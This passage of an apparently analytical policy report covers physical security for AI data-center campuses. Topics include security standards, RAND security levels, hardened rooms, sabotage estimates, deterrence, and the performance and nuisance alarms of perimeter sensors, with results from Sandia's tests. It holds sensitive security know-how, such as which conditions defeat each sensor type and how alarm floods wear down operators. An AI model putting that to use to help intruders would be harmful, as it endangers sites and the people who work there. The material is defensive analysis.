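The main standards leave the owner a lot of choice. TIA-942, from the Telecommunications Industry Association, sorts data centers into four levels. According to *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), the levels cover architecture, power, cooling, cabling, redundancy, safety and physical security. A high level therefore depends on much more than the perimeter.

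The European standards series EN 50600 and the international series based on it, ISO/IEC 22237, each have a part on security. They divide a site into areas with four classes of protection. The lowest class is for places open to the public, and the highest is for rooms that only specified staff who need to be there may enter. The owner uses a risk assessment to decide how much protection each area needs.

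UK government guidance from the National Protective Security Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre also starts with a risk assessment. It treats the perimeter as one layer of protection, along with buildings, data halls, staff and suppliers.

At the site boundary, this means controlling who enters and choosing barriers and sensors to suit the assessed risk. The approach works for sites as different as an office basement and a thousand-acre campus. But none of these documents includes a design basis threat (DBT), so two owners can follow them and still prepare for very different attackers.

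The Security Industry Association takes the same approach in its principles. It wants security staff to help choose the site before the company buys or leases land. This matters especially for a campus because the plot largely determines the length of the fence. When two measures protect equally well at the same total cost, the association prefers the one that interferes less with operations.

Budgets show roughly how much security owners have chosen to buy. Dunton puts physical security at 5% or less of the build budget at many data centers, and sometimes below 1% for major companies building at scale. Her illustrative budget covers land, buildings, power, cooling and fire suppression but has no line for computers, so security is an even smaller share of the full cost of an AI campus. She also says security is often the first item cut when money is short, although fear of failing an audit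 makes such cuts rarer than in other industries.

Spending a low percentage on security does not prove that a site is badly protected, because more expensive cooling raises the total cost without making the fence more expensive. *Why Physical Security Is Critical to the Future of Data Centers* (Lemke, 2026) also discloses that the white paper was supported by Pavion, a company that installs security systems and would gain from higher spending.

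### What the 2026 surveys measured

AFCOM's 2026 survey found that 84% of respondents had changed their physical security requirements over the previous 12 to 24 months. Kleyman reports that the most common changes were more surveillance, stricter vetting of vendors and contractors, and stronger perimeter security and access controls. Human threats were a top concern for 61% of respondents and ransomware for 58%. Human threats ranked first for the first time in ten years.

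These figures show that many operators are paying attention, but they are a weak measure of how much has changed. Neither Kleyman's article nor AFCOM's page for its *State of the Data Center 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) gives the sample size or names an outside sponsor. AFCOM recruited at least some respondents through an open link, which Kleyman (2025) posted in *From The Desk of Bill Kleyman*, offering a $10 gift card to each of the first 100 people to respond. People who care about the subject may be more likely to answer such an invitation.

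The previous year's figure was 78%, according to AFCOM's *Ninth Annual State of the Data Center Industry Report*. If each survey had 300 randomly chosen respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of about six points. The periods the surveys cover also overlap, so an operator could report the same change in both years. A reported change may be anything from a new fence to a new form for contractors.

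AFCOM's members mostly run traditional data centers, according to Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* (2026), so the survey results are weak evidence about the largest AI campuses. Responses were due in November 2025, so the results also don't reflect any changes operators made after the March 2026 drone strikes on AWS data centers in the Gulf.

Uptime Institute's *2026 Security Survey* (2026) had 826 respondents, but it covers cybersecurity and the systems that run data centers, not perimeters. Neither survey measures how often intruders get in or what they do once inside, which would best test the case for commercial security.

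### The public's losses

The main objection, and the starting point for advocates of nuclear-style protection, is that an owner weighs its own losses and not the public's. In the earlier example, the owner stood to lose $300 million and had no financial reason to pay for an armed force. If the same attack would cost everyone else another $3 billion, the total expected loss rises from $600,000 to $6.6 million a year, and the $5 million force is worth its cost if it removes more than about three-quarters of the risk. The owner will still not hire the guards, because its own expected loss is still $600,000 a year.

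The public's losses could be large. Dave Wulf, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told Bloomberg Government that all the other critical infrastructure sectors rely on AI data centers, and that an attack might affect banks, hospitals, pipelines and the defense industry, among others. Some former officials, lawyers and people in the industry also told Bloomberg Government that data centers should perhaps have security closer to that of nuclear plants.

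The industry replies that protection should depend on risk. The Security Industry Association wants formal risk assessments to guide spending, with stronger security where an attack is more likely or would do more harm. Owners already have billions of dollars at stake, and a customer with unusual needs, such as a defense agency, can pay for more protection under its contract. One strict rule for every data center would waste money at sites whose loss would hardly matter. Quick recovery also protects both the public and the owner.

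This is a good argument against treating all data centers like nuclear plants. It does not fully answer the objection, because the association's principles do not require an owner to count harm to outsiders. Contracts help the customers who sign them, but a hospital patient has no contract with the data center that runs the hospital's software. Good recovery could keep the public's losses small if the owner has spare capacity and has shown that switching to it works.

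The size of those losses is also uncertain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had planned to study how data-center failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that a partial government shutdown had halted the work. Such a study would help identify the campuses whose loss would harm the public enough to justify more than ordinary commercial security.

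## The case against relying on the outer fence

Critics of the outer fence are concerned more with where on the site an owner should spend money than with who should confront an intruder, which is the main disagreement between advocates of nuclear-style protection and advocates of commercial security. They assume the fence will not stop a serious attacker. A spy can work through a network, a supplier or an employee without crossing it, and it may only briefly delay a well-prepared saboteur.

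Critics who worry about the theft of model weights conclude from this premise that the rooms holding them should be hardened, while those who worry about sabotage put more trust in retaliation, quick repair and the government. The two arguments need separate replies, because a measure that prevents theft may do little to keep a campus running.

When the Foundation for American Innovation writes that AI training clusters shift security away from a perimeter model, it means the boundary of the computer network. Its point, that huge amounts of data now move between machines inside that boundary, has no bearing on fences.

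### Hardened rooms against theft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Nobody can put up a secure building in six months, so the group's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on what a company must plan years ahead, including construction. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or stop.

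The physical requirements come from the US rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where agencies and contractors handle closely held intelligence. The draft uses the term "Red Zone" for an area that may hold protected information. Its walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous enclosure, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps eavesdroppers from picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off.

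People enter a Red Zone through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. Sensors cover every entry point and detect movement inside. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may go in without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

Computers that work directly with the weights sit in a further isolated part of the network, the Weight Enclave, where a physical limit on connections restricts how fast data can leave. In its own proposal for SL5, RAND (2024) suggests that no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave a fully isolated network. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take 20 months to leave. The limit works equally well against a hacker abroad and an intruder at a keyboard. The walls and the two-person rule make it harder to remove the hardware itself, and none of these measures depends on the outer fence.

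The draft also gives responders five minutes to respond to an alarm if secret material lies open in the room, and fifteen if staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify which limit applies to a hall of running chips. Five minutes is the safer assumption, because chips must hold the weights in memory to use them. Under either limit, the alarm comes from the room, so responders have to be close to the Red Zones rather than to every point on a fence that may be 14 km long. Whether five minutes is soon enough depends on how long the walls delay an intruder.

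The draft lists perimeter fencing only as a layer that a site "may" include, along with access controls on the building and controlled areas around the Red Zones. These layers are meant to raise the chance of detecting intruders before they reach a Red Zone. The US intelligence standard *ICS 705-1* gives such layers more weight, allowing a SCIF inside the United States that has them to use lighter construction and have a longer alarm response time. It requires them for a SCIF abroad because the threat is greater. A fence can therefore partly make up for weaker walls. But other layers, such as a guarded building, may do the same, so the standard is not a reason to put sensors around a whole campus.

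Rules for intelligence offices may not suit halls full of computers. Thiergart and colleagues expect that SL5 may need an updated version of those rules, with additions for AI data centers. One of them, Luis Cosio, was due to present such an addition, AI705, at a July 2026 workshop, according to the agenda from NIST (2026). The government's timetable for its own update has become less clear. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield reports that a memo of May 4, 2026 removed a planning mechanism that had led many contractors to work towards 2028. The 2021 technical specifications remain in force for now.

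Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would also certify its rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A company that writes its own design basis threat (DBT) raises a similar problem, because in both cases the company that pays for the protection also judges whether it is good enough.

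### RAND's security levels

The term SL5 comes from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights from theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It described five levels of protection, each of which includes all the protections of the levels below it. SL1 relies on the normal guards and access controls of a cloud provider's data center, and SL2 also restricts visitors and logs their visits. The table shows the three higher levels.

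| Level | Attackers it is meant to thwart | Main physical measures | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, insiders | Two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders, for example hourly | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Guards and electronic systems on every route to the weights; further approval even for two people entering together; no phones or other digital devices nearby | 4 |
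| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards at all times; nobody alone with the system; protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence | 8 |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. The eight layers cover both digital and physical security.

None of RAND's five security levels calls for a fence around the site. A staffed gate in a fence might count as one of the two checkpoints at SL3, but so would a second locked door inside the building. RAND calls for armed guards at SL5, which is closer to the nuclear model than to ordinary commercial security, but it disagrees with advocates of a strong outer perimeter about where the guards should stand.

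RAND's security levels rest on expert judgment, not tests of real sites. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also considered only the theft of weights and left the problem of keeping the computers running for others to study. The omission of a fence from the levels is therefore some evidence about how to prevent theft, but not sabotage.

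In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a type of SL5 facility that a company could build now with proven technology. These data centers would only run trained models, and would use strictly separated parts and devices that let data flow in only one direction. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for most customers, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An owner with a few such uses could protect them very heavily and leave the rest of the campus with ordinary security. The proposal does not solve the security problem for a campus that trains new models.

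### What the hardened rooms leave out

The main reply to the argument for hardened rooms is that a room can protect information and still stop working. The chips in a Red Zone need power and cooling, and much of the equipment that supplies them stands outside the data halls. An AI campus that loses power for a week loses a week of computing, even if no information leaks. SCIF rules address a different problem. NCSC's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives their purpose as protecting information from eavesdropping, observation and disclosure, and detecting unauthorized entry.

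Thiergart and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They want to protect the availability of AI systems as well as their secrecy, but they have not settled how far to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. Critics of the outer fence can answer that an owner should harden this equipment too, but cooling plant has to release heat outdoors, so the owner cannot simply move it into a sealed room. Its protection would look more like an inner fence with its own sensors, similar to what nuclear plants build around their protected areas.

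The hardened core may also be much larger than a room. The draft places every system that needs direct access to protected weights inside a Weight Enclave, including systems for training and running models. On a campus devoted to such models, that could mean most of the data halls. Fairwater's three buildings have 1.2 million square feet under roof. If they were equal, square and single-storey, their outer walls would total 2.3 km, while a fence around a square site with the campus's area would be 4.5 km long. The core's boundary would be about half as long as the fence, and an owner would have to build it to a far higher standard.

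Staffing would also be expensive, because every technician without the top clearance would need a continuous escort and a large hall needs constant maintenance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether an enclave has to be a whole building, a room or a shielded rack. If shielded racks are enough, the argument for concentrating on the core becomes considerably stronger.

### The Gladstone study of sabotage

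The best-known public claim about sabotage comes from Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the company Gladstone AI. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and data-center executives. In November 2024 they visited a data center that housed AI computers for a large cloud company, accompanied by intelligence professionals and former members of elite US special forces units. They later spoke to people responsible for security at other AI data centers.

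One of the former operators estimated that an attacker could destroy a key part of the infrastructure for less than $20,000. When the visitors asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris conclude from these estimates that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months.

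Comparing $30,000 with $2 billion exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because the attack would interrupt the facility's use without destroying all of it. If the facility loses its value evenly over five years, six months of lost use is worth about $200 million, which is still more than 6,000 times the higher estimate of the attacker's costs. Delay to an important AI project could cost much more. Harris and Harris worry mainly about a race with China in which months might be decisive.

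Harris and Harris have thin evidence for such a striking figure. The cost is one person's estimate, which assumed that the attacker could get the necessary parts, and nobody tested the attack. It is unclear whether the budget includes training, travel and reconnaissance. The repair time is a judgment by someone who knew the site, but it was also given in conversation. Harris and Harris visited more than one data center but describe only the November 2024 visit in detail. They were also arguing for much tighter security around a possible government superintelligence project.

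Harris and Harris also redacted the method of attack, for good reason, but this means readers cannot check whether a stronger perimeter, closer guards or some other measure would have stopped it. The study is good evidence that experienced people found a serious problem at one site, but much weaker evidence that fences are a poor investment. Harris and Harris also say that simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack, so the $20,000 to $30,000 figure may not apply to a site that has made them.

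Harris and Harris's most practical advice is to involve, from the design stage, people who have carried out such operations. They would look for weaknesses in the plans, run tabletop exercises and stage tests during construction. Harris and Harris also suggest building small prototypes, perhaps a single group of eight chips, and correcting the faults before building at full scale. Critics of the outer fence and advocates of nuclear-style testing could both support this, since neither knows in advance which weaknesses a test will find.

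### Attribution and retaliation

Harris and Harris do not believe anyone can build an impenetrable data center. They would instead make it hard to attack one without leaving evidence of who was responsible, so that a hostile state has to expect retaliation. A campus would not need to defeat every possible team of saboteurs if the government sending them judged the consequences too severe.

In a hypothetical case, a state values a year's delay to a rival's AI program at $1 billion and expects retaliation to cost it $5 billion. If it cares only about these sums, the threat of retaliation deters it when the chance of attribution is above one in five. Better evidence raises that chance, so sensors and cameras along the fence can be useful even where they cannot bring guards in time. Their recordings may help investigators, who still have to connect the intruders to the government that sent them.

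Deterrence may fail at that connection. Harris and Harris themselves expect that China might deniably sabotage an American AI company, and they describe hostile states as working through covert networks of surrogates. People in the intelligence world told them that states often train or back supposedly independent groups. If the state in the example thinks there is only a one in ten chance that anyone will trace the attack to it, the threatened retaliation has an expected cost of $500 million, half of what the state hopes to gain.

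The threat of retaliation also does little to deter attackers who do not care what happens to them. The nuclear DBT describes attackers who are willing to die, and a lone attacker with a grievance may have no government or property to threaten. Deterrence works best against a state that has a lot to lose and expects investigators to identify it. A campus still needs to detect and stop the other attackers on the ladder, or limit the damage they can do.

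### Spare parts and dispersal

Spare parts limit the damage no matter who attacks. Harris and Harris report that many critical data-center components are on back-order for years and that many come from China, whose suppliers might put China's own AI projects first. Much of a long outage may therefore be spent waiting for a replacement, and keeping a spare in storage removes that wait.

The $2 billion facility in the earlier estimate loses about $33 million in value for each month it stands idle. A $10 million spare that cuts a six-month outage to one month saves about $167 million. Over ten years, the spare costs $1 million a year, ignoring storage and interest. It pays for itself if the chance of needing it is more than about 1 in 170 each year. Accidents and ordinary breakdowns count towards that chance, so the owner does not have to know how likely sabotage is.

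An attack that damages more equipment than the owner has in storage will still cause a long outage, and a full set of spares for a large campus would be very expensive. Spares also don't prevent injuries to staff or theft of model weights. They are a good first purchase for parts that take years to replace, but those parts still need protection.

An owner can also spread the computing over several sites so that one attack cannot stop all of it. Losing one of four equal sites removes a quarter of the capacity. But dispersal requires more fence. A square campus of 1,200 acres needs 8.8 km, while four square sites of 300 acres need 17.6 km in total, along with four sets of gates and four groups of responders. Dispersal saves money on security only if the owner accepts lighter protection at each site because each matters less.

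Dispersal also makes the weights harder to protect from theft. Each additional copy needs its own secure rooms, and RAND wants companies to keep copies in a small number of closely controlled places. The SL5 draft requires each Weight Enclave to stay within a single facility. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives carried between sites. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training one model across distant sites infeasible, because the sites have to exchange so much data. They suggest, as a speculative example, training in which the sites exchange their updates once a day on physical media.

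Running a finished model is easier to spread across several sites than training one, because each site can serve users with its own copy. Using several sites is therefore a stronger alternative to a heavily guarded perimeter for a company that mostly serves customers than for one whose most valuable work is a single training run.

### The government's part

Some of the attackers these critics worry about are foreign states. A company cannot retaliate against a state or defend itself against wartime strikes like those on Gulf data centers in March 2026. ARI (2026), a report from a US AI policy advocacy group, argues that no company can defend alone against weaknesses across the AI sector. It recommends that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, share more information with companies and fund security research. The report mainly covers malicious code and attacks that take services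 offline, so its argument applies only indirectly to the physical protection of a campus.

Governments can help secure AI campuses in ways that a better fence cannot replace. RAND expects that companies will need help from the national security community to put all the SL5 measures in place. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks can ever be good enough, because a company lacks a government's powers to investigate people. IAPS recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hire managers for programs on AI hardware and the physical supply chain. It also wants a forthcoming federal rule on reporting cyber incidents to cover AI data centers.

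Even with this kind of government help, a campus under attack depends on its own barriers and on whoever can arrive in time. Intelligence may give a warning beforehand, and the armed forces may punish the attacker afterwards. A policy of leaving defence against foreign states to the government still needs an agreement about who responds to a small team on the ground, since a foreign government may have sent it.

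Federal guidance does not yet settle how much protection the boundary should have. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST published in July 2026, compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers. It covers the computing environment, meaning the systems that store data, run AI models and control users' access. It leaves the site perimeter, the buildings, the controls for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative.

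The NIST draft also omits the buildings that critics want to harden and the power and cooling controls that their opponents worry about, so its omission of the fence does not mean that NIST considers the fence unimportant. The public comment period ended on September 25, 2026. An owner who follows the draft will have advice on securing the computers, but not on how to divide a security budget between the outer fence, the halls and the plant that keeps them running.

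## Can sensors find an intruder along kilometres of fence?

All three positions depend on sensors, whether the owner puts them along the outer fence or around a hardened core. The sensors have to detect a careful intruder without reacting to every fox, gust and shower. A more sensitive setting catches more intruders but also raises more nuisance alarms.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide for nuclear plants, recommends dividing the boundary into zones with separate alarms. A zone is usually no longer than 100 m, so that a person standing at one end can see all of it. Its sensors should detect anyone weighing 35 kg or more who walks, runs, crawls, jumps or rolls across it. They should produce no more than one nuisance alarm and one false alarm (an alarm with no identifiable cause) a day.

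*Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) gives the current standard as a 90% probability of detection, shown with 95% confidence. Testers cross the zone 30 times, and the sensor must detect every crossing. A sensor that detects 90% of crossings has a 4% chance of passing (0.9³⁰). *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a US military design guide, puts the best realistic detection rate for a single system at 95%, and a sensor that good would pass only about one time in five. A failed test is therefore a reason to look for a fault, as the rules require, but does not prove there is one.

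Testing a long fence this way is a lot of work. If staff test each of 80 zones with 30 crossings twice a year, they must make 4,800 crossings a year.

### What each sensor reacts to

Fence disturbance sensors detect the swaying and rattling of a fence when someone climbs or cuts it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2017 technical report on intrusion detection describes versions that use switches, magnets and coils, crystals or a special cable. In a fibre-optic version, movement changes the pattern of light coming out of the far end of a glass fibre attached to the fence. The processor usually raises an alarm only after several disturbances within a set time. Requiring more disturbances reduces nuisance alarms but also lowers the probability of detection.

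A taut-wire sensor is a fence of tightly stretched wires that raises an alarm when someone bends or cuts one. An electric-field sensor also uses wires, but it can detect a person who does not touch them. One wire creates an electric field and another measures it. A human body, which is mostly water, disturbs the field as it comes close.

Buried-cable sensors use two parallel cables with small gaps in their shielding. Radio energy leaks out of one cable and into the other, and a person crossing above them changes how much gets through. Some versions send pulses and can locate the crossing to within a metre or two. Installers have to dig a trench along the whole protected length.

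A microwave sensor has a transmitter at one end of a zone and a receiver at the other, and anything that moves between them alters the signal. Infrared sensors send several narrow beams of invisible light between two columns and raise an alarm when something blocks a beam for long enough. The table gives the coverage and common nuisance sources from the commission's technical report.

| Sensor | Typical coverage | What sets it off wrongly |
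|---|---|---|
| Fence disturbance | The fence that carries it | Wind moving the fence |
| Taut wire | Up to 100 m between anchor posts | Serious ice storms, heavy debris in high winds |
| Electric field | A strip up to 2 m wide | The start of heavy rain, wet snow, animals, wet plants |
| Buried cable | A strip 3 to 4 m wide | Flowing or rippling water, passing vehicles, groups of small animals |
| Microwave beam | About 100 m | The first seconds of hard rain, rippling puddles, rabbits, flocks of birds |
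| Infrared beams | 100 m, or 80 m where visibility is often poor | Thick fog, heavy snow, flocks of birds, low sun |

Terrain often determines the choice of sensor. Microwave and infrared beams need flat ground, while fence sensors and buried cables can follow a slope. According to the commission's draft guide, designers should also consider nearby transformers before choosing electric-field or buried-cable sensors, which matters on a campus with its own substations.

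Radar, lidar and cameras cover an area instead of a line. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the reflections to locate an object and measure how it is moving. Lidar does the same with laser light. Thermal cameras detect the heat people give off, so they work in the dark. Ordinary cameras need light but give the operator a more familiar picture. Software compares successive images from either kind of camera and marks anything that moves.

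Area sensors can watch the ground on both sides of a fence, which gives earlier warning, but they also pick up more harmless movement. Video software watching a field of grass on a windy day produces many nuisance alarms, according to the Sandia report *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025). A manufacturer's quoted range cannot replace tests on site, because soil, sunlight and wind vary along the boundary. Horowitz expects that regulators would want each segment tested separately for this reason.

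### The double fence and its cost

Many nuclear sites put their sensors in a cleared strip between two fences. The Department of Energy's *Perimeter Intrusion Detection and Assessment System (PIDAS)* defines this kind of system as barriers, clear zones, lighting and electronic systems that support one another around a protected area. The outer fence keeps animals, passers-by and blowing rubbish away from the sensors. The bare ground gives the cameras a clear view, and gravel drains rainwater before puddles form. *Design of a physical security perimeter fencing system*, a Sandia publication, says that these needs often make the perimeter take up more land than the designers wanted.

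Sandia National Laboratories (2023) listed the equipment for a double fence around a square site 400 m on each side. The last column of the table lists five times as much equipment, for the 8 km boundary of a square 1,000-acre campus.

| Equipment | 1.6 km boundary | 8 km boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | 17 | 85 |
| Microwave sensors | 34 | 170 |
| Cameras | 17 | 85 |
| Light poles | 48 | 240 |
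| Field distribution boxes | 8 | 40 |
| Fence, inner and outer | 3.3 km | 16.4 km |

The clear zone in this design is 9 m wide, so 8 km of it takes up about 18 acres, or less than 2% of the campus.

Owners rarely publish the cost of a strip per kilometre, which depends heavily on the ground and on how far power has to be run. *Pricing pitfalls when evaluating perimeter intrusion detection systems* (Security Solutions Media, 2012) describes a 23 km military site where power for the equipment on the fence would have cost over $1 million, or at least $43,000 per kilometre. That was many times the price of the detection system itself.

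Even a very high price for a strip would be small next to the value of a large campus. At an assumed $10 million per kilometre, a strip along the 7.5 km boundary estimated for Abilene would cost $75 million, or 0.24% of the $31.2 billion capital cost that Epoch AI gives for the campus. Upkeep is a better argument against a strip than the purchase price. So is further construction on the campus, because an owner who adds buildings for ten years may have to move the boundary and pay for parts of the strip twice.

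### One real alarm in 2,700

An 8 km fence has 80 zones of 100 m. If each zone produces one nuisance alarm a day, which meets the target, the control room receives 80 a day, or one every 18 minutes. The target also allows one false alarm per zone per day, and with those included an alarm would arrive every nine minutes. At the same nuisance rate, a 14.4 km fence, the length estimated for Hyperion, would produce a nuisance alarm every ten minutes.

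Real intrusions are far rarer. If one intruder crosses the 8 km fence every 30 days and the probability of detection is 0.9, the sensors raise an average of 0.9 real alarms and 2,400 nuisance alarms in that time, so about one alarm in 2,700 is real. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.96% of the time. Russell and Stern, in *Advancing Intrusion Detection Sensor Performance Using Deliberate Motion Analytics*, warn that excessive nuisance alarms make security staff complacent.

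For one alarm in ten to be real, the whole fence could produce only about eight nuisance alarms a month. Each zone could produce only one every ten months, a standard about 300 times stricter than the nuclear target.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides, calculates the chance of detecting an intruder by multiplying the chance that a sensor raises an alarm by the chance that somebody assesses it correctly. If a sensor picks up 90% of intruders and operators correctly judge 95% of those alarms, the site recognises 86% of intruders. If tired operators judge only 60% correctly, the result falls to 54%, and a sensor that picks up 99% raises it only to 59%. Better cameras or fewer nuisance alarms would help such a site more than better sensors.

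Nuisance alarms also come in bursts, because rain or wind affects many zones at once. Evans, Parks and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Domestic Small Modular Reactor Security by Design*, considered a hypothetical reactor site near Portland, Oregon, with 43 inches of rain a year and fog about a third of the time. Deer, elk, bears, foxes and large birds could set off its sensors. Russell shows a radar screen from a brief shower with about 100 nuisance alarms and one real one. An operator who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need about 50 minutes to check them all, and the real one could be anywhere in the queue.

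Recorded video shortens the work. The guidance Horowitz describes accepts fixed cameras that show the operator the moment of the alarm and the period just before it. It also accepts guards at fixed posts who each watch one direction, but a fence this long would need very many of them.

### Combining two sensors

A second sensor can raise the probability of detection or reduce nuisance alarms, depending on how the system combines the two sensors' alarms. Suppose the sensors are independent and each has a 0.9 probability of detecting an intruder. If an alarm from either is enough, an intruder escapes detection only when both fail, so the probability of detection is 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, but the control room receives the nuisance alarms of both. If the system requires both alarms, the probability of detection falls to 0.9², or 0.81, but the control room receives a nuisance alarm only when both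 sensors are triggered at about the same time.

Such coincidences are rare if the causes are unrelated. In this example, each sensor produces one nuisance alarm per zone per day, and the system raises an alarm only when both sensors go off within 30 seconds. The other sensor's alarm can come up to 30 seconds before or after the first sensor's, which is one minute of the day's 1,440. A zone would therefore average one coincidence in 1,440 days, and 80 zones together would average one every 18 days. The table also shows a rule that requires alarms from any two of three sensors.

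| Rule | Probability of detection | Nuisance alarms from 80 zones | Real alarms, with one intrusion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.90 | One every 18 minutes | 1 in 2,700 |
| Either of two | 0.99 | One every 9 minutes | 1 in 4,800 |
| Both of two | 0.81 | One every 18 days | 1 in 3 |
| Any two of three | 0.97 | One every 6 days | 1 in 6 |

Real sensors are not fully independent, since a storm can set off two at once. If 5% of nuisance alarms came from causes that affect both sensors, requiring both to trigger would still leave about four a day. Both sensors can also miss the same crossing, and two sensors that always miss the same crossings detect no more than one would. For these reasons, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide recommends pairing sensors that work in different ways.

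### Sandia's tests of fusion software

Sandia and a small company, Management Sciences, have developed software called Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), which combines sensors less rigidly. Radar, lidar and thermal cameras run at high sensitivity and report every possible contact. The software filters out the usual background noise, links contacts into tracks when they fit together in place and time, and examines each track's position, direction and speed. Raindrops and moving grass mostly produce scattered contacts, while a person walking towards the site produces a steady track. When the software raises an alarm, a movable camera turns to the spot and shows the operator a picture.

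Sandia has tested DMA inside double fences, on open ground beyond them, on a shoreline and against drones. *Deliberate Motion Analytics Fused Radar and Video Test Results* (Russell) describes an early trial that combined radar and video among moving foliage. Reports on pilot installations at nuclear plants followed, covering Donald C. Cook and Waterford III in 2022 and Monticello in 2024. *Overview of the Physical Security Pathway* (St. Germain and Osborn, 2022) describes plans for at least four weeks of continuous measurements at two plants. Russell reported in 2025 that DMA improved detection and reduced nuisance alarms everywhere except at a water intake, where tests were still under way.

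The most detailed results are in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026). In a test beyond the fence, people tried to cross 35 times in each of four ways: walking, running, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling flat. The system detected all 140 attempts. Detecting 35 out of 35 shows, with 95% confidence, that the probability of detection is at least 92% for each type of intruder.

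That test provides much less evidence on nuisance alarms, because Sandia collected nuisance alarm data for only 28 hours. A system with no nuisance alarms in that time could still have a true rate as high as 2.6 a day, and the test didn't cover a full year's weather. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide recommends collecting data for the first year after installing a new system.

Sandia also simulated the boundary of a small reactor site with sides of 400 m. Testers made 408 crossings straight through the zone, 120 at corners and 48 diagonally, and Russell reports that the results exceeded the Department of Energy's requirements. Russell estimates that the design would cost 40% less than a traditional double fence. It uses 1.9 km of fence instead of 3.3 km and needs no trenches for power or data and no lights for detecting intruders, although guards may still want some. *New Security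 Concepts for Advanced Reactors* (Evans, Russell and Cipiti, 2022) presents such savings as a way to help small reactors compete with other sources of electricity.

The cheaper design needs more land because its clear zone is 40 m wide instead of 9 m. Around a square 1,000-acre campus, the wider zone would take up about 79 acres instead of 18. A campus whose buildings cover less than a tenth of its land may have the space, but only if the owner keeps parked vehicles, stored materials and later buildings out of the zone.

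Sandia's drone tests measured nuisance-alarm rates. Over 95 flights, Sandia compared three commercial radars alone with the same radars when DMA combined each one's data with data from a receiver that picks up drones' radio signals. The receiver alone detected 25% of flights and had no nuisance alarms.

| Radar | Flights detected alone | Flights detected with DMA | Nuisance alarms a day alone | Nuisance alarms a day with DMA |
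|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
| Second | 54% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
| Third | 80% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

If each radar's detections were independent of the receiver's and an alarm from either was enough, the three pairs would detect 42%, 66% and 85% of flights. DMA did about as well as this rule or slightly better while removing at least 94% of the nuisance alarms. This is good evidence that software can avoid much of the trade-off in the simple rules. Even the best combination missed about one flight in eight, though, and detecting drones is a different task from detecting people on the ground.

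The 2025 report is a plan for a harder test of DMA. After Sandia briefed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in July 2024, the NRC asked for an assessment of whether DMA had weaknesses that earlier tests had not revealed. Russell planned a test area at Sandia on ungraded ground with mown grass, covered by radar, lidar and thermal cameras. Staff would first make ordinary crossings at 10 m intervals to check that the equipment worked. Specialists from Sandia, the NRC and, if they could attend, other agencies would then try to cross without setting off an alarm.

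The assessment was due to finish in June 2026. Sandia expected to classify any weaknesses it found, so a campus owner may have to rely on a government body's judgement of whether the system is good enough. The plan covered only physical intrusion, because the software was not yet developed enough for a cybersecurity assessment. Sandia expects to complete the commercial version in September 2028.

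Nuclear plants also face a legal obstacle. Horowitz concludes that DMA could meet the detection and assessment rules, but that a plant would need several exemptions to replace its double fence and isolation zone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s June 2026 proposal would remove part of this obstacle by making isolation zones voluntary. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* had already called the existing guide to perimeter alarms technically out of date. An AI campus needs no exemptions and could install the system sooner, but no regulator would check the installation.

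The Sandia results do not apply directly to a campus whose boundary is at least five times as long and where thousands of people may be working. DMA can distinguish people from rain and foliage, but a surveyor walking towards the fence moves as deliberately as an intruder, so guards still have to find out who the person is.

### The Y-12 break-in

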